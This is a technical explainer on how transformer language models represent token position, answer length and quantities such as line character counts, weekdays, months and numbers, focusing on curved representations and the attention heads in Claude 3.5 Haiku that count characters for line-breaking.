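Haviv and colleagues suggest that the causal mask lets the model estimate how many tokens precede the current one. For example, a head that attends equally to n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n. If the first token has a recognisable vector, its share of the output shrinks as the text gets longer. This would also explain the loss of precision at later positions, because 1/10 and 1/11 are much easier to tell apart than 1/1000 and 1/1001. To test the role of the mask, they trained models that fill in missing words and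 can attend in both directions. These models had a perplexity of 147 without a position encoding and about 4 with one.

*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a probe can recover position even from an untrained causal transformer, and that it does better with more layers. Readable position is therefore partly a by-product of the architecture. To check whether their trained model used position, Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a chosen one, which raised the model's loss from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model depends on word order, but not that it can tell a token is the 500th.

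*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) disputes that the causal mask works as a full position code. In its experiments, the training data favoured either the start or the end of each sequence. Models with rotary or sinusoidal encodings learned whichever preference the data had, but models with only the mask learned only the preference for the start. The paper concludes that the mask creates a bias towards early tokens, which helps only on tasks that favour those tokens.

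### Absolute position in rotary models

RoPE makes scores depend on distance, so a rotary model might be expected to have no access to absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, show why it does. A head converts its scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Even if every score is a function f of distance alone, the weight is

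A_ij = exp(f(i − j)) / Z_i, with Z_i = Σ exp(f(d)) for d = 0 to i

Z_i has i + 1 terms because of the mask, so it grows with the current position. It changes quickly at the start of a text but hardly changes later if distant tokens receive low scores.

The first token provides another clue to position. It can attend only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends on nothing else. Llama and Mistral models start every text with the same marker, and Ruscio and colleagues found that the vector at this position was identical across eight different prompts. This constant vector gives later tokens a fixed reference point.

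The researchers measured the effect by predicting each attention head's scores from the distance between two tokens alone, then adding the tokens' absolute positions to see how much more variation these explained. On texts of 256 tokens, the average gain was between 1.4 and 1.8 percentage points in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. The gain was concentrated at the beginning of the text. In the Llama model, absolute position explained an extra 30% of the variation for the first five tokens and 0.3% after token 200.

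Removing the causal mask reduced the average gain to 35% of its original size in Llama, 12% in Mistral and 9% in Qwen. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the lost part to the mask and the rest to position information in the residual stream. This division is only approximate, because they measured scores before the softmax, which Z_i can affect only through the output of earlier layers, and because none of these models had learned to work without a mask.

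Absolute position does not seem to occupy a single direction in these models. Deleting the direction that best predicted position in Llama-3.2-1B reduced the gain by 3%, while removing 52 random heads reduced it by 17%. The researchers did not test whether either source of position information affects what the models write.

Image models are a useful comparison because they normally have no causal mask. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that removing all rotations from four rotary models reduced the accuracy of position probes to chance. With the rotations in place, the models derive absolute position from the edge of the image, much as a language model can use the first token of a text.

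### How much the model has written

A model writing a 50-word summary needs to track the length of its answer so far, which differs from its position in the whole text. After a prompt of 200 tokens, the tenth token of the answer is at position 210. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) looked for a representation of this length in Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

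Researchers asked language models to shorten sentences from news articles. Some prompts gave no target length, some gave the number of tokens to delete, and the most detailed also gave the length of the source and the number of tokens to keep. As a model wrote its summary, the researchers saved each layer's activations and the number of tokens written so far. They then trained a small neural network to predict that number from the activations.

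The probe predicted the number of tokens already written best from the second layer's attention output, with an R² of up to 0.99. It also worked well on the first layer's attention output alone, but mostly failed once the researchers added the layer's input vector to that output. More detailed length instructions did not improve the probe. The high R² alone does not show that a model uses this number to decide when to stop, and the probe did not measure how many tokens were left to write.

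In Llama-2-13B-Chat, Moon and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the 5,120 units in the second layer's attention output. The best single unit reached an R² of 0.11 without a target length and 0.38 with the most detailed prompt, so the information is spread over many units. They then intervened by multiplying the most predictive units by factors between −10 and 10 while the model wrote. With the most detailed prompt, positive factors shortened the summaries and negative ones lengthened them. Applying the same factors to the least predictive units had little effect.

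In one example, the model normally produced a seven-word summary of a 22-word sentence about a footballer who might miss a match. Multiplying the ten most predictive units by 10 shortened the summary to six words. Multiplying them by −10 lengthened it to 19 words, which were the source sentence without its first three words. The intervention may have changed the model's estimate of how much it had written, but it could also have disrupted its ability to shorten a sentence.

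The effect also varied between models. Scaling these units did not effectively control length in models such as Llama 3 and Phi-3, which use grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values. Scaling worked after Moon and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the task. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, when no target length was given, fine-tuning raised the best unit's R² from 0.11 to 0.42. Fine-tuning may therefore have created or strengthened a link between these units and length.

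### From tokens to characters and items

A model could not tell from an exact token count alone whether "aluminum" fits on a line. One token may be a comma and another a ten-letter word, so two lines of nine tokens can differ by dozens of characters. With rotary encoding, an attention head can find a newline nine tokens back, but that distance does not show how many characters lie in between. Token counts are also a poor measure of position in a list, because one item may be a single token and the next may be twenty.

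*Tiny Mech Interp Projects* speculates that models compute their own position schemes, such as the position of a word rather than a token. Another such scheme would be a count of the characters in the current line, which the model would have to compute from the lengths of the tokens.

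## Why quantities are stored on curves

A line can contain 150 characters or more, and a model must tell neighbouring counts apart to break lines correctly. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count on a curve in a few dimensions, rather than along a single axis or with a separate direction for each value. Other researchers have found curves for weekdays, months, years and ordinary numbers. The drawbacks of using a single axis or separate directions partly explain why models use curves.

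### The cost of a single axis

On a single axis, every extra character moves the vector by the same distance δ. If the vector for 1 has length δ, the vector for 150 is 150 times as long, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that transformers work poorly with such a wide range of lengths. A smaller δ would keep the vectors short but make 41 hard to distinguish from 42, because later layers have to detect each step against the noise in the residual stream.

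Normalisation adds to the problem. Before an attention or MLP block reads the residual stream, the model rescales each vector to a standard length, so the block receives little more than a direction. Points on a ray from the origin all have the same direction and would become identical. Points on a line that misses the origin have different directions, but these span at most 180 degrees, however long the line is, and they crowd together towards its ends. Suppose the line's nearest point to the origin is at distance h and represents a count of 0, and each character moves the vector h/10 along the line. The directions for counts 1 and 2 then differ by 5.6 degrees, and those for 149 and 150 by less than 0.03 degrees.

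### The cost of a direction for every value

Giving each value its own direction, at right angles to the others, keeps all the vectors the same length but uses 150 dimensions for one quantity. Line-breaking requires several such quantities, and the residual stream must also hold everything else the model has computed about the text.

Gurnee and colleagues add that this scheme works poorly when estimates are noisy. If a model's estimate is split between 41 and 43, it might write a mixture of those two directions, which doesn't overlap with the direction for 42. If the numbers instead lie on a gentle curve, the midpoint between 41 and 43 is close to 42.

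A circle of 150 evenly spaced points needs only two dimensions. Its vectors all have the same length, and neighbours are 2.4 degrees apart. The model can separate neighbours further by adding two dimensions in which the points go round twice as fast, and another two in which they go round three times as fast. With equal weight on all three rotations, neighbours are 5.2 degrees apart in six dimensions. The faster rotations each put some distant points in the same place, but the slowest rotation keeps those points distinct, much as a clock's hour hand distinguishes times when the minute hand is in the same position.

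### Comparing two quantities

A model also has to compute with its counts, for example by comparing the character count with the line width. An attention head makes such comparisons through its score, the dot product of query and key. If the count i and the width k each lie along a single axis, the score has the form

score = (a·i + b)(c·k + d)

where a, b, c and d depend on the head's weights. For any given i, this is a straight line in k, so the highest score always goes to the smallest or the largest width. No choice of weights makes the head respond most strongly when k is exactly five more than i. A second coordinate that holds the square of each number would fix this, but the points would then lie on a parabola, which is already a curve, and the square of 150 is 22,500.

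On a circle, count i sits at angle θi and width k at angle θk. A matrix R that rotates the circle by 5θ moves every count five places on, and the score becomes

(R v_i) · v_k = cos(θ(k − i − 5))

The score is highest when k = i + 5. Rotary position encoding relies on the same identity, but its rotations are built in, whereas here the model learns the rotation and applies it to a quantity it has computed. Heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku detect the end of a line this way. A linear map can stretch or shift points on a single axis, but neither operation produces a score that peaks in the middle.

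### Why similarity rises again with distance

On curves that use several speeds of rotation, vectors for nearby values are similar. As the values get further apart, the similarity becomes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and derive it from Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves.

Suppose a set of values lies on a circle, and the vector for each value should be similar to its neighbours and at right angles to all the others. With as many dimensions as values, this is easy. The table of similarities is then a circulant matrix, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted by one place. Its eigenvectors are waves around the circle: a constant, a wave that completes one cycle, a wave that completes two, and so on. Each frequency takes up two dimensions, one for a cosine and one for a sine, except the constant and (when the number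 of values is even) the fastest wave, which take up one each.

In fewer dimensions, the closest approximation keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which for a smooth peak are the slow waves. These add up to a peak at distance zero, but without the discarded fast waves to cancel them everywhere else, their sum dips below zero and rises again.

A case with 12 points shows this in numbers. Keeping the constant and the first two frequencies, with equal weight on each dimension, gives point j the five-dimensional vector

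v_j = (1, √2 cos(2πj/12), √2 sin(2πj/12), √2 cos(4πj/12), √2 sin(4πj/12)) / √5

Every vector has length 1, and the similarity of two points d steps apart is

g(d) = (1 + 2cos(2πd/12) + 2cos(4πd/12)) / 5

| Steps apart, d | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, g(d) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

At three steps, the first cosine is 0 and the second is −1, so the similarity is (1 + 0 − 2)/5 = −0.2. At six steps, they are −1 and 1, which gives 0.2. The similarity is therefore higher at six steps than at three, even though six steps is the furthest apart two points can be. With all 12 dimensions, the similarity would be 1 at distance zero and 0 everywhere else.

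Equal weights make the effect especially clear. If the faster waves had much less weight, the dip would shrink or disappear. Strong ringing therefore suggests that a curve separates neighbours sharply in few dimensions. Negative similarities alone are weaker evidence, because researchers often subtract the average vector before they compare points, which forces some similarities below zero.

The same 12 points show how one matrix can move a whole curve along itself. Point j sits at an angle of 30j degrees in the plane of the first frequency and 60j degrees in the plane of the second. The matrix leaves the constant unchanged, rotates the first plane by 30 degrees and rotates the second by 60. Point 3, at 90 and 180 degrees, moves to 120 and 240 degrees, which is point 4. The same matrix takes v_j to v_(j+1) for all j, so applying it five times moves every point five steps. The ripples therefore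 do not prevent a head from comparing two quantities at a fixed offset.

A character count does not wrap round from 150 to 1, so a closed circle can only be an approximation. The approximation is fairly good for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Fourier waves account for at most 10% less of the variation in the measured curve than the same number of principal components, the directions that account for the most variation possible.

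### A simulation of crowded points

Gurnee and colleagues also built a simple physical model to see whether ripples would arise without being built in. They placed 100 numbered points on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions and treated the numbering as a closed loop. Each point attracts the six points before it and the six after it, and repels all the others. They chose this range to match the typical error of their character-count probes, about five characters. The points move under these forces, with some friction.

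The points settled into a rippled curve, and their similarities showed two rings. Adding dimensions or narrowing the range of attraction made the curve bend more and strengthened the ringing. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball.

The simulation shows that crowding many ordered points into a few dimensions can produce ripples. The researchers chose the forces themselves, so it does not show that training exerts such forces on a model. The simulation can also get stuck in a poor arrangement, especially in three dimensions, where a curve on a sphere tends to cross itself. A more serious limit is that no single matrix slides the simulated curves along themselves, whereas one does for both the Fourier curve and the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Crowding alone therefore does not explain this property, which makes the curve useful for comparisons.

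### Circles for days and months

A sparse autoencoder has no single feature for a circle, but it can represent one with several features that point in similar directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues searched for circles by grouping similar features and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). In GPT-2, they found groups in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lie in order around a circle. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

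They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly and Mistral 7B answered 125, but on the 49 weekday questions Llama 3 8B got only 29 right and Mistral 7B got 31. To test whether the models use the circle, the researchers took the vector at the day or month token, moved its position on the circle to another point, and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with one from a prompt about the other day or month. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the answer depended on the angle.

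They fitted this circle to the task, so the fitting may have created it. However, the plane they had already found by grouping features worked nearly as well in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. After interventions there, the new answer outscored the old one by an average of 2.0 with that plane and 2.6 with the fitted one. When they applied the same two planes in layer 6, the plane found by grouping features still gave a lead of 2.3, while the fitted one had almost no effect.

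A model can also have these circles without being able to use them for arithmetic. GPT-2 correctly answered 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions, about as many as it would get by guessing.

Even a model that answers such questions well may not add by moving round the circle. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Arithmetic in the Wild* finds a circle at the token that names the month, but the model combines the month with the number of months in layer 18, at the end of the prompt. The circle for the answer appears there only in layers 22 to 25. For "six months after August", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 into February. Copying activations from month questions into addition prompts made the model give the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September.

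These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues. Intervening at "August" changes which month the later layers receive, so the answer changes no matter how the model then does the addition. The circle therefore seems to encode the month without doing the addition itself.

Even when a model places the seven days on a circle, the points between them may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts Mistral 7B's vector for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday, as though the circle represented time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* reports similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but argues against this reading. Clock times shifted the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts.

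In the same study, moving the vector halfway towards the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by about a minute at most. A change of the same size in a direction outside the plane of the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours. When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, the vector moved towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. These results suggest that the model represents weekdays as seven separate states rather than as points on a continuous scale. The finding may not apply to character counts, which have many more values, packed much closer together.

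### Helices for numbers

Ordinary numbers have both an overall size and repeating properties, such as being even or ending in 3. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99 in a way that combines the two. They describe the vector for a number a as

helix(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100)

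where C is a fitted matrix. The first term is a straight line, and each value of T adds a circle that repeats after T numbers. With one circle, this would be an ordinary helix. The circle for 10 tracks the last digit, much like the mod-10 features that successor heads use, while the line and the circle for 100 help to separate 13 from 23.

To test whether the models use this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark took addition prompts, changed the first number and replaced its vector with the original number's point on the helix. They measured how much this raised the score of the original answer. In GPT-J, the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original number's real vector, 6.13 for the top principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. Deleting the helix from the model's activations harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole vector.

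Numbers have other structure besides the helix. The helix worked less well than the principal components for dividing by five, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0.

Adding two numbers on a circle is harder than comparing them at a fixed offset. A head that always looks five places ahead needs only one rotation, but in 24 + 37 the size of the rotation depends on the other number. The required identity is

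cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and a fixed matrix cannot multiply two inputs together. In GPT-J, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for both numbers to the end of the prompt. MLP blocks 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into scores for the answer.

### Years, colours, tables and birth dates

Similar shapes appear for quantities that have little to do with arithmetic. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-2 Small places the years of the twentieth century on a curve, and that one of OpenAI's text-embedding models arranges colours in a cycle of hues. Gurnee and colleagues observe that the published curves for colours, years and dates resemble the baseball seam from their simulation. They found the same seam, with ringing, when they trained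 probes to read a cell's row or column number in large text tables.

A birth year differs from these table positions because the model has to recall it. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) shows that low-dimensional subspaces of the activations correlate strongly with such numeric facts. When the researchers changed a model's activations along a "birth year" direction, the year the model gave for a person shifted too. Stronger changes shifted the year further, and changes in the opposite direction shifted it the other way.

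A single axis would behave this way, but a gentle curve with an overall direction from early to late could give the same result. The test also requires less precision than line-breaking, because the stated year only has to move the right way, whereas an error of one character can decide whether a word fits. Recalled and computed numbers can therefore take similar forms in the residual stream, and we can't tell which kind a number is from the shape alone.

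### Lower resolution at larger values

People find it easier to tell 10 objects from 12 than 100 from 102. This pattern, known as Weber's law, suggests that we perceive numbers on a roughly logarithmic scale. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, where the vectors for consecutive numbers get closer together as the numbers grow. The character-counting features of Claude 3.5 Haiku show the same trend, with features for higher counts each covering a wider range. Evenly spaced points on a circle do not capture this, which is one reason the Fourier description of the character-count curve is only approximate.

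*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) compares explanations for the distances between number vectors. The logarithm of the numbers accounts for 55% to 63% of the variation, and the number of digits for 8% to 15%. An earlier study found that probes fit a linear scale better than a logarithmic one. Both results can be true because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range.

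However, the study is not evidence against helices. The researchers had planned to look for repeating patterns only if smooth scales fitted the data poorly, and the smooth scales fitted well.

Resolution does not always fall as values rise. In GPT-2 Small, the representations of recent years of the twentieth century are further apart than those of earlier ones. One possible explanation is that models devote more space to values that are common in text, such as small numbers and recent years. A running count may also lose precision because small errors in token lengths can add up along the line.

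### Packing or the statistics of text

On the arguments so far, models store quantities on curves because many distinguishable values must fit into a few dimensions. This idea goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied small networks that had to represent more features than they had dimensions. Independent and equally important features spread out like electric charges repelling each other on a sphere. Correlated features distorted this arrangement, and according to the paper, a full theory of such cases was still far off.

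Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, propose that the shapes come from the text itself. They start with simple word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. For two words i and j, the relevant quantity is approximately

M_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words together and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. Such models learn the eigenvectors of this table that have the largest eigenvalues. In Wikipedia, how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Each row of the months' table is therefore roughly a shifted copy of the one above, and its eigenvectors are waves.

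This is the same mathematics that produces ringing, with co-occurrence in place of the similarity that a model would ideally want. It also predicts how large each wave should be. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the nth wave around a circle has an amplitude proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ measures how slowly co-occurrence falls off. Slow waves are the largest, so the top two dimensions show a circle and further dimensions add ripples. For sequences with two ends, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found a good match with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal vectors of large language models, although their proofs cover only the word embeddings.

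Their theory also helps explain why a linear probe can succeed on a curve. They show that a weighted sum of slow and fast waves can approximate a straight line, and that the approximation improves as the probe gets more dimensions.

Karkada and colleagues deleted all 144 entries for pairs of months from a co-occurrence table of 25,000 words, and the resulting vectors still placed the months in a circle in the right order (they left out "May", which has other meanings). Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, so the order could be recovered from how often they occur with each month. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover it, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

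The statistical explanation is better supported for months and weekdays. GPT-2 has both circles but cannot do the arithmetic that might have made them useful, and word embeddings form a circle of months without performing any such task. For character counts, the need to compare them precisely is a more natural explanation of the curve. No word means "42 characters into the line", so a table of words has no row for it, and the model has to construct the vector itself.

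*Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that transformers and linear recurrent networks learn number vectors with the same repeating periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, and attributes this to shared training data and tokenization. But the networks differ in how well a probe can read a number's remainder from those vectors. The paper proves that the repeating pattern is necessary for such a probe to work, but not sufficient. The data may therefore determine which periods appear without determining whether the model can use them.

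The two explanations can also work together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, 2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words that appear in passages of internet text. The networks had too few dimensions to keep all the words apart, yet they arranged correlated words in clusters and cycles instead of spreading them out as far as possible. This happened more often with weight decay, a training method that discourages large weights. In these networks, the shortage of dimensions forced words to share space, and the statistics of the text determined which words shared it.

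To tell the explanations apart, researchers could measure co-occurrence in the training text, use it to predict the size of each wave, and compare the predictions with the waves in the trained model. Fast waves that were stronger than predicted would suggest a pressure to separate neighbouring values. Researchers could also train two models on the same prose, one with lines wrapped at a fixed width and one with line breaks at random. Words would co-occur equally often in both texts, but the character count would help only the first model predict line breaks. If a count curve appeared only in that model, word co-occurrence alone could not explain it.

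## How a model counts the characters in a line

To study line-breaking with known answers, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a varied collection of prose and put new ones at the last word boundary that kept each line within k characters, for k = 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150. With k = 40, the first line of the Gettysburg Address is "Four score and seven years ago our", which has 34 characters. The next word, "fathers", would bring it to 42, so from this line alone the limit could be anything from 34 to 41. The second line has 40 characters, and adding the next word, "a", would again make 42, so the limit must be 40 or 41.

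Claude 3.5 Haiku adapts about as quickly as this example suggests it could. On 200 passages wrapped at widths from 20 to 140 characters, it assigned high probability to newlines in the right places by the third line. Even with a perfect count, the model would make some errors, because it may predict a short word where the text has a long one.

The central quantity is the character count, the number of characters since the last newline, including those in the current token. In the aluminum prompt, the count at "called" is 42. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* later used the same setup for open models, with 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters.

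### Ten features and a curve

Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some features in their sparse dictionary depend on how far along the line a token is. Two of these are active at "called", one covering character counts of about 35 to 55 and the other about 45 to 65. To find the rest, the researchers averaged every feature's activation at each character count and looked for features whose averages varied a lot and rose and fell smoothly. They found ten.

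The features' ranges overlap, so two features are active for most counts, and their relative strengths narrow the count down further than either could alone. Dictionaries of three sizes contained features with very similar ranges. The researchers compare the features to place cells, neurons in the brains of mice and other mammals that fire when the animal is in a particular spot.

This gradual shift from one feature to the next suggested that the features mark points along a continuous curve. To find this curve, the researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 vectors. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. In the first three, the vectors form a twisting curve that looks like a helix, and the other three add a more complicated twist. The ten features alone can reconstruct this curve closely, with slight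 kinks near each feature's direction.

This is also the clearest evidence against the count lying along a single axis. If it did, one dimension would account for nearly all the variation among the averages. The linear probe's R² of 0.985 is compatible with either a straight line or a curve.

Averages don't show how much individual tokens scatter around the curve. To measure how precisely the model represents the count of a single token, Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 logistic probes, one for each count, on the residual stream after layer 1. The probes had a root mean square error of about five characters. This is consistent with an R² of 0.985, because an error of five characters would correspond to an R² of about 0.987 if counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150.

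An error of five characters is large for this task, since "aluminum" is only one character too long for its line, but the estimate improves after layer 1. When the researchers trained new probes after each of the first four layers, the similarity between probes for different counts became more sharply peaked with every layer, meaning neighbouring counts became easier to tell apart.

### Deleting and replacing the count

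Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this subspace. In one early layer, they deleted the part of each activation that lies along the main dimensions of the 150 averages. As a control, they deleted a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Deleting the count subspace made the model much worse at predicting the next token only when that token was a newline.

This result is expected if these dimensions represent the count and little else. The researchers acknowledge that deleting a subspace can also damage unrelated features that share it. They consider this less of a problem here because the count is active on so many tokens, which leaves less room for other features to share its dimensions.

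The researchers replaced the count in the aluminum prompt with a range of other values. They did this in three adjacent early layers, at both "also" and "called", so that the counts of the last two tokens stayed consistent. Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace altered the model's prediction of a newline.

The replacement is stronger evidence than the deletion because removing part of an activation can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to counting, whereas the replacement leaves the activation close to what the model would have at another point in a line. However, the deletion was tested on many passages and the replacement on only one prompt.

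*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar deletion in another model. Removing a character-count subspace in layer 5 increased the line-breaking error. On 150-character lines, for example, the error rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters.

### The length of each token

The model stores the length of each token in the token's initial vector. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these vectors separately for each token length from 1 to 14 characters. Three dimensions account for 70% of the variation among the averages. The averages lie around a circle in two of these dimensions and go up and down in the third, much like the larger curve for the character count.

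The sparse dictionary also has layer-0 features for short, medium and long tokens. These features overlap, and some common tokens activate none of them. The researchers suspect that the length of each of these common tokens is partly encoded in a feature that responds only to that token.

Other models also store token lengths. In *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024) trained a small neural network to predict a token's length from its initial vector, then tested it on tokens not used in training. The mean squared error was 0.35 for LLaMA2-7B, or a typical error of about 0.6 characters. For Word2Vec, a simple word-embedding model, it was 9.48, or about three characters. This suggests that simple word co-occurrence carries little information about length, although the two models also had different vocabularies and training data.

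Spelling was harder to recover from the LLaMA2-7B vectors. Hiraoka and Okazaki trained a network to name the character at a given position in a token, and it was right 51% of the time when the position was counted from the start and 42% when it was counted from the end. Line-breaking requires only the length, so a model could do it well without knowing spellings reliably.

A probe for length may partly detect a word's frequency and meaning, which are correlated with its length. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) points out that short words tend to be frequent function words, while longer ones are often rarer and have more specific meanings. These correlations seem unlikely to explain an error as small as 0.6 characters, but they could account for some of the pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku's averages.

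Length also becomes harder to read from a model's activations in deeper layers. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (Peng, Chai and Søgaard, 2025) used linear regression to predict word length from the activations of six open models. The predictions were best in the early layers, and some models preserved length information much better than others. A model that needs token lengths for counting would therefore benefit from using them early, and Claude 3.5 Haiku already has a reasonable character count after layer 0.

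### Adding up lengths with one head

Attention has to combine the lengths of different tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simplified way for a single head to do this. The head uses the last newline as an attention sink, a token that receives whatever attention the head does not give to other tokens.

At the start of a line, the newline receives all the attention. Each later token takes a fixed share α, so after j tokens the newline has 1 − αj left. The head writes nothing for the newline. For any other token, it writes a vector in a fixed direction u, with a length proportional to the number of characters in the token. If c_1 to c_j are the token lengths and C is the character count, the output is

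output = (1 − αj) · 0 + α(c_1 + … + c_j) · u = αC · u

The output therefore grows in proportion to the character count. The table below applies this to the last line of the aluminum prompt, with α = 0.1. It assumes that the comma is one token and every other token is a word or number with the space before it.

| Token | Characters, including any space | Attention left on the newline | Output along u | Character count |
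|---|---|---|---|---|
| element | 7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 7 |
| with | 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 12 |
| atomic | 7 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 19 |
| number | 7 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 26 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 29 |
| , | 1 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 30 |
| also | 5 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 35 |
| called | 7 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 42 |

At "called", the output is 4.2, and dividing by α gives the correct count of 42. The head could also reach this result by giving longer tokens more attention and writing the same vector for each token.

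With α = 0.1, the newline has no attention left after ten tokens, so the head cannot count any further. A smaller α would let the head count over longer lines but weaken its output. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model could instead use several heads that start counting at different points in the line.

The softmax function creates another difficulty, because it does not give each token a fixed share. Suppose the newline attracts as much attention as N ordinary tokens, and all the tokens after it score equally. Each of those j tokens then gets a share of 1/(N + j), and the output along u is

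C / (N + j)

If N is 100, the output stays nearly proportional to the count on a short line but is weak, at only 0.39 for "called". If N is 5, the output is 3.2 at "called", but further along the line it levels off towards the average token length. Lines of 30 and 60 average tokens would then give similar outputs.

Even if the shares were exact, this head would represent the count along a single axis, which makes counts harder to tell apart and compare. The model needs a curve, which it builds from several heads.

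### How head L0H1 estimates the count

The layer-0 heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku use the last newline as an attention sink. They estimate how many tokens the line has so far, multiply by an average token length, and correct the result if the tokens are unusually long or short, rather than adding up exact token lengths.

Each head attends only to the newline for the first s tokens of a line, where s varies by head. After that, it spreads its attention over up to r recent tokens. Once it stops attending to the newline, the line must contain at least about s + r tokens. Tokens have a median length of 4 characters and a mean of about 4.5. At roughly 4 characters per token, the head's estimate of the line's length is around 4s characters while it attends to the newline and 4(s + r) after it stops.

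The correction depends on what the head writes for tokens of different lengths. To work this out from the weights, Gurnee and colleagues calculated

P_cᵀ W_OV E_t

where E_t is the average initial vector of tokens with t characters and P_c is the probe for character count c. A large positive value means that attending to a token of length t makes the head favour the count c. For most of the heads they examined, the effect reverses at a token length of about four characters.

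The researchers describe one head in detail. L0H1 (head 1 in layer 0) attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens.

| Where L0H1 attends | Counts it favours | Counts it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| The newline | 5 to 20 | 30 to 80 |
| Recent tokens, before any correction | About 40 | – |
| Recent tokens shorter than 4 characters | 10 to 35 | Above 40 |
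| Recent tokens of 5 characters or more | Above 40 | 10 to 35 |

The starting values come from simple averages. When L0H1 attends to the newline, the line probably has at most three tokens, which amount to about 15 characters and rarely reach 30. When the head no longer attends to the newline, the line has about eight tokens, or about 40 characters at five per token, including spaces. If the head splits its attention between the newline and later tokens, its output is a mixture of the two cases.

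In the aluminum prompt, "with" is the second token of the last line, so L0H1 should attend to the newline and favour counts of 5 to 20. The true count is 12. "Called" is the eighth token, so the head should start from about 40. The eight tokens average 5.25 characters, which is longer than usual, so the correction should favour counts above 40, and the true count is 42.

The correction matters more when the tokens are very short. The line "it is up to us to do it" also has eight tokens, if each word is one token, but only 23 characters. The starting value of 40 would be 17 characters too high, and the correction would shift the estimate to between 10 and 35.

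This method is rough, and L0H1 alone could not count a long line. Once the newline is out of its range, the head's attention pattern no longer distinguishes the twelfth token in the line from the twentieth. Other heads change over at different points and cover other parts of the line. Most of these heads also attend more to longer tokens, which gives those tokens more weight in the estimate.

### From straight pieces to a curve

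The average output of each layer-0 head lies roughly along a straight ray in the three main dimensions of the count subspace. The sum of these outputs is curved because the heads respond at different points in the line of text and write in different directions.

In a hypothetical example with two heads, head A's output grows from 0 to 1 over the first four tokens and stays there. Head B's output stays at 0 for those four tokens, then grows to 1 over the next four, in a direction at right angles to head A's. Their combined output starts at (0, 0) and reaches (1, 0) after four tokens and (1, 1) after eight, so it turns a corner even though each head's output follows a straight line. The corner is rounder if the two outputs grow over overlapping ranges of tokens, and more heads can bend the path again or turn it back.

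Several heads together also give the model information that no single head provides. Head A's output is the same after eight tokens as after four, but the heads' combined output is different.

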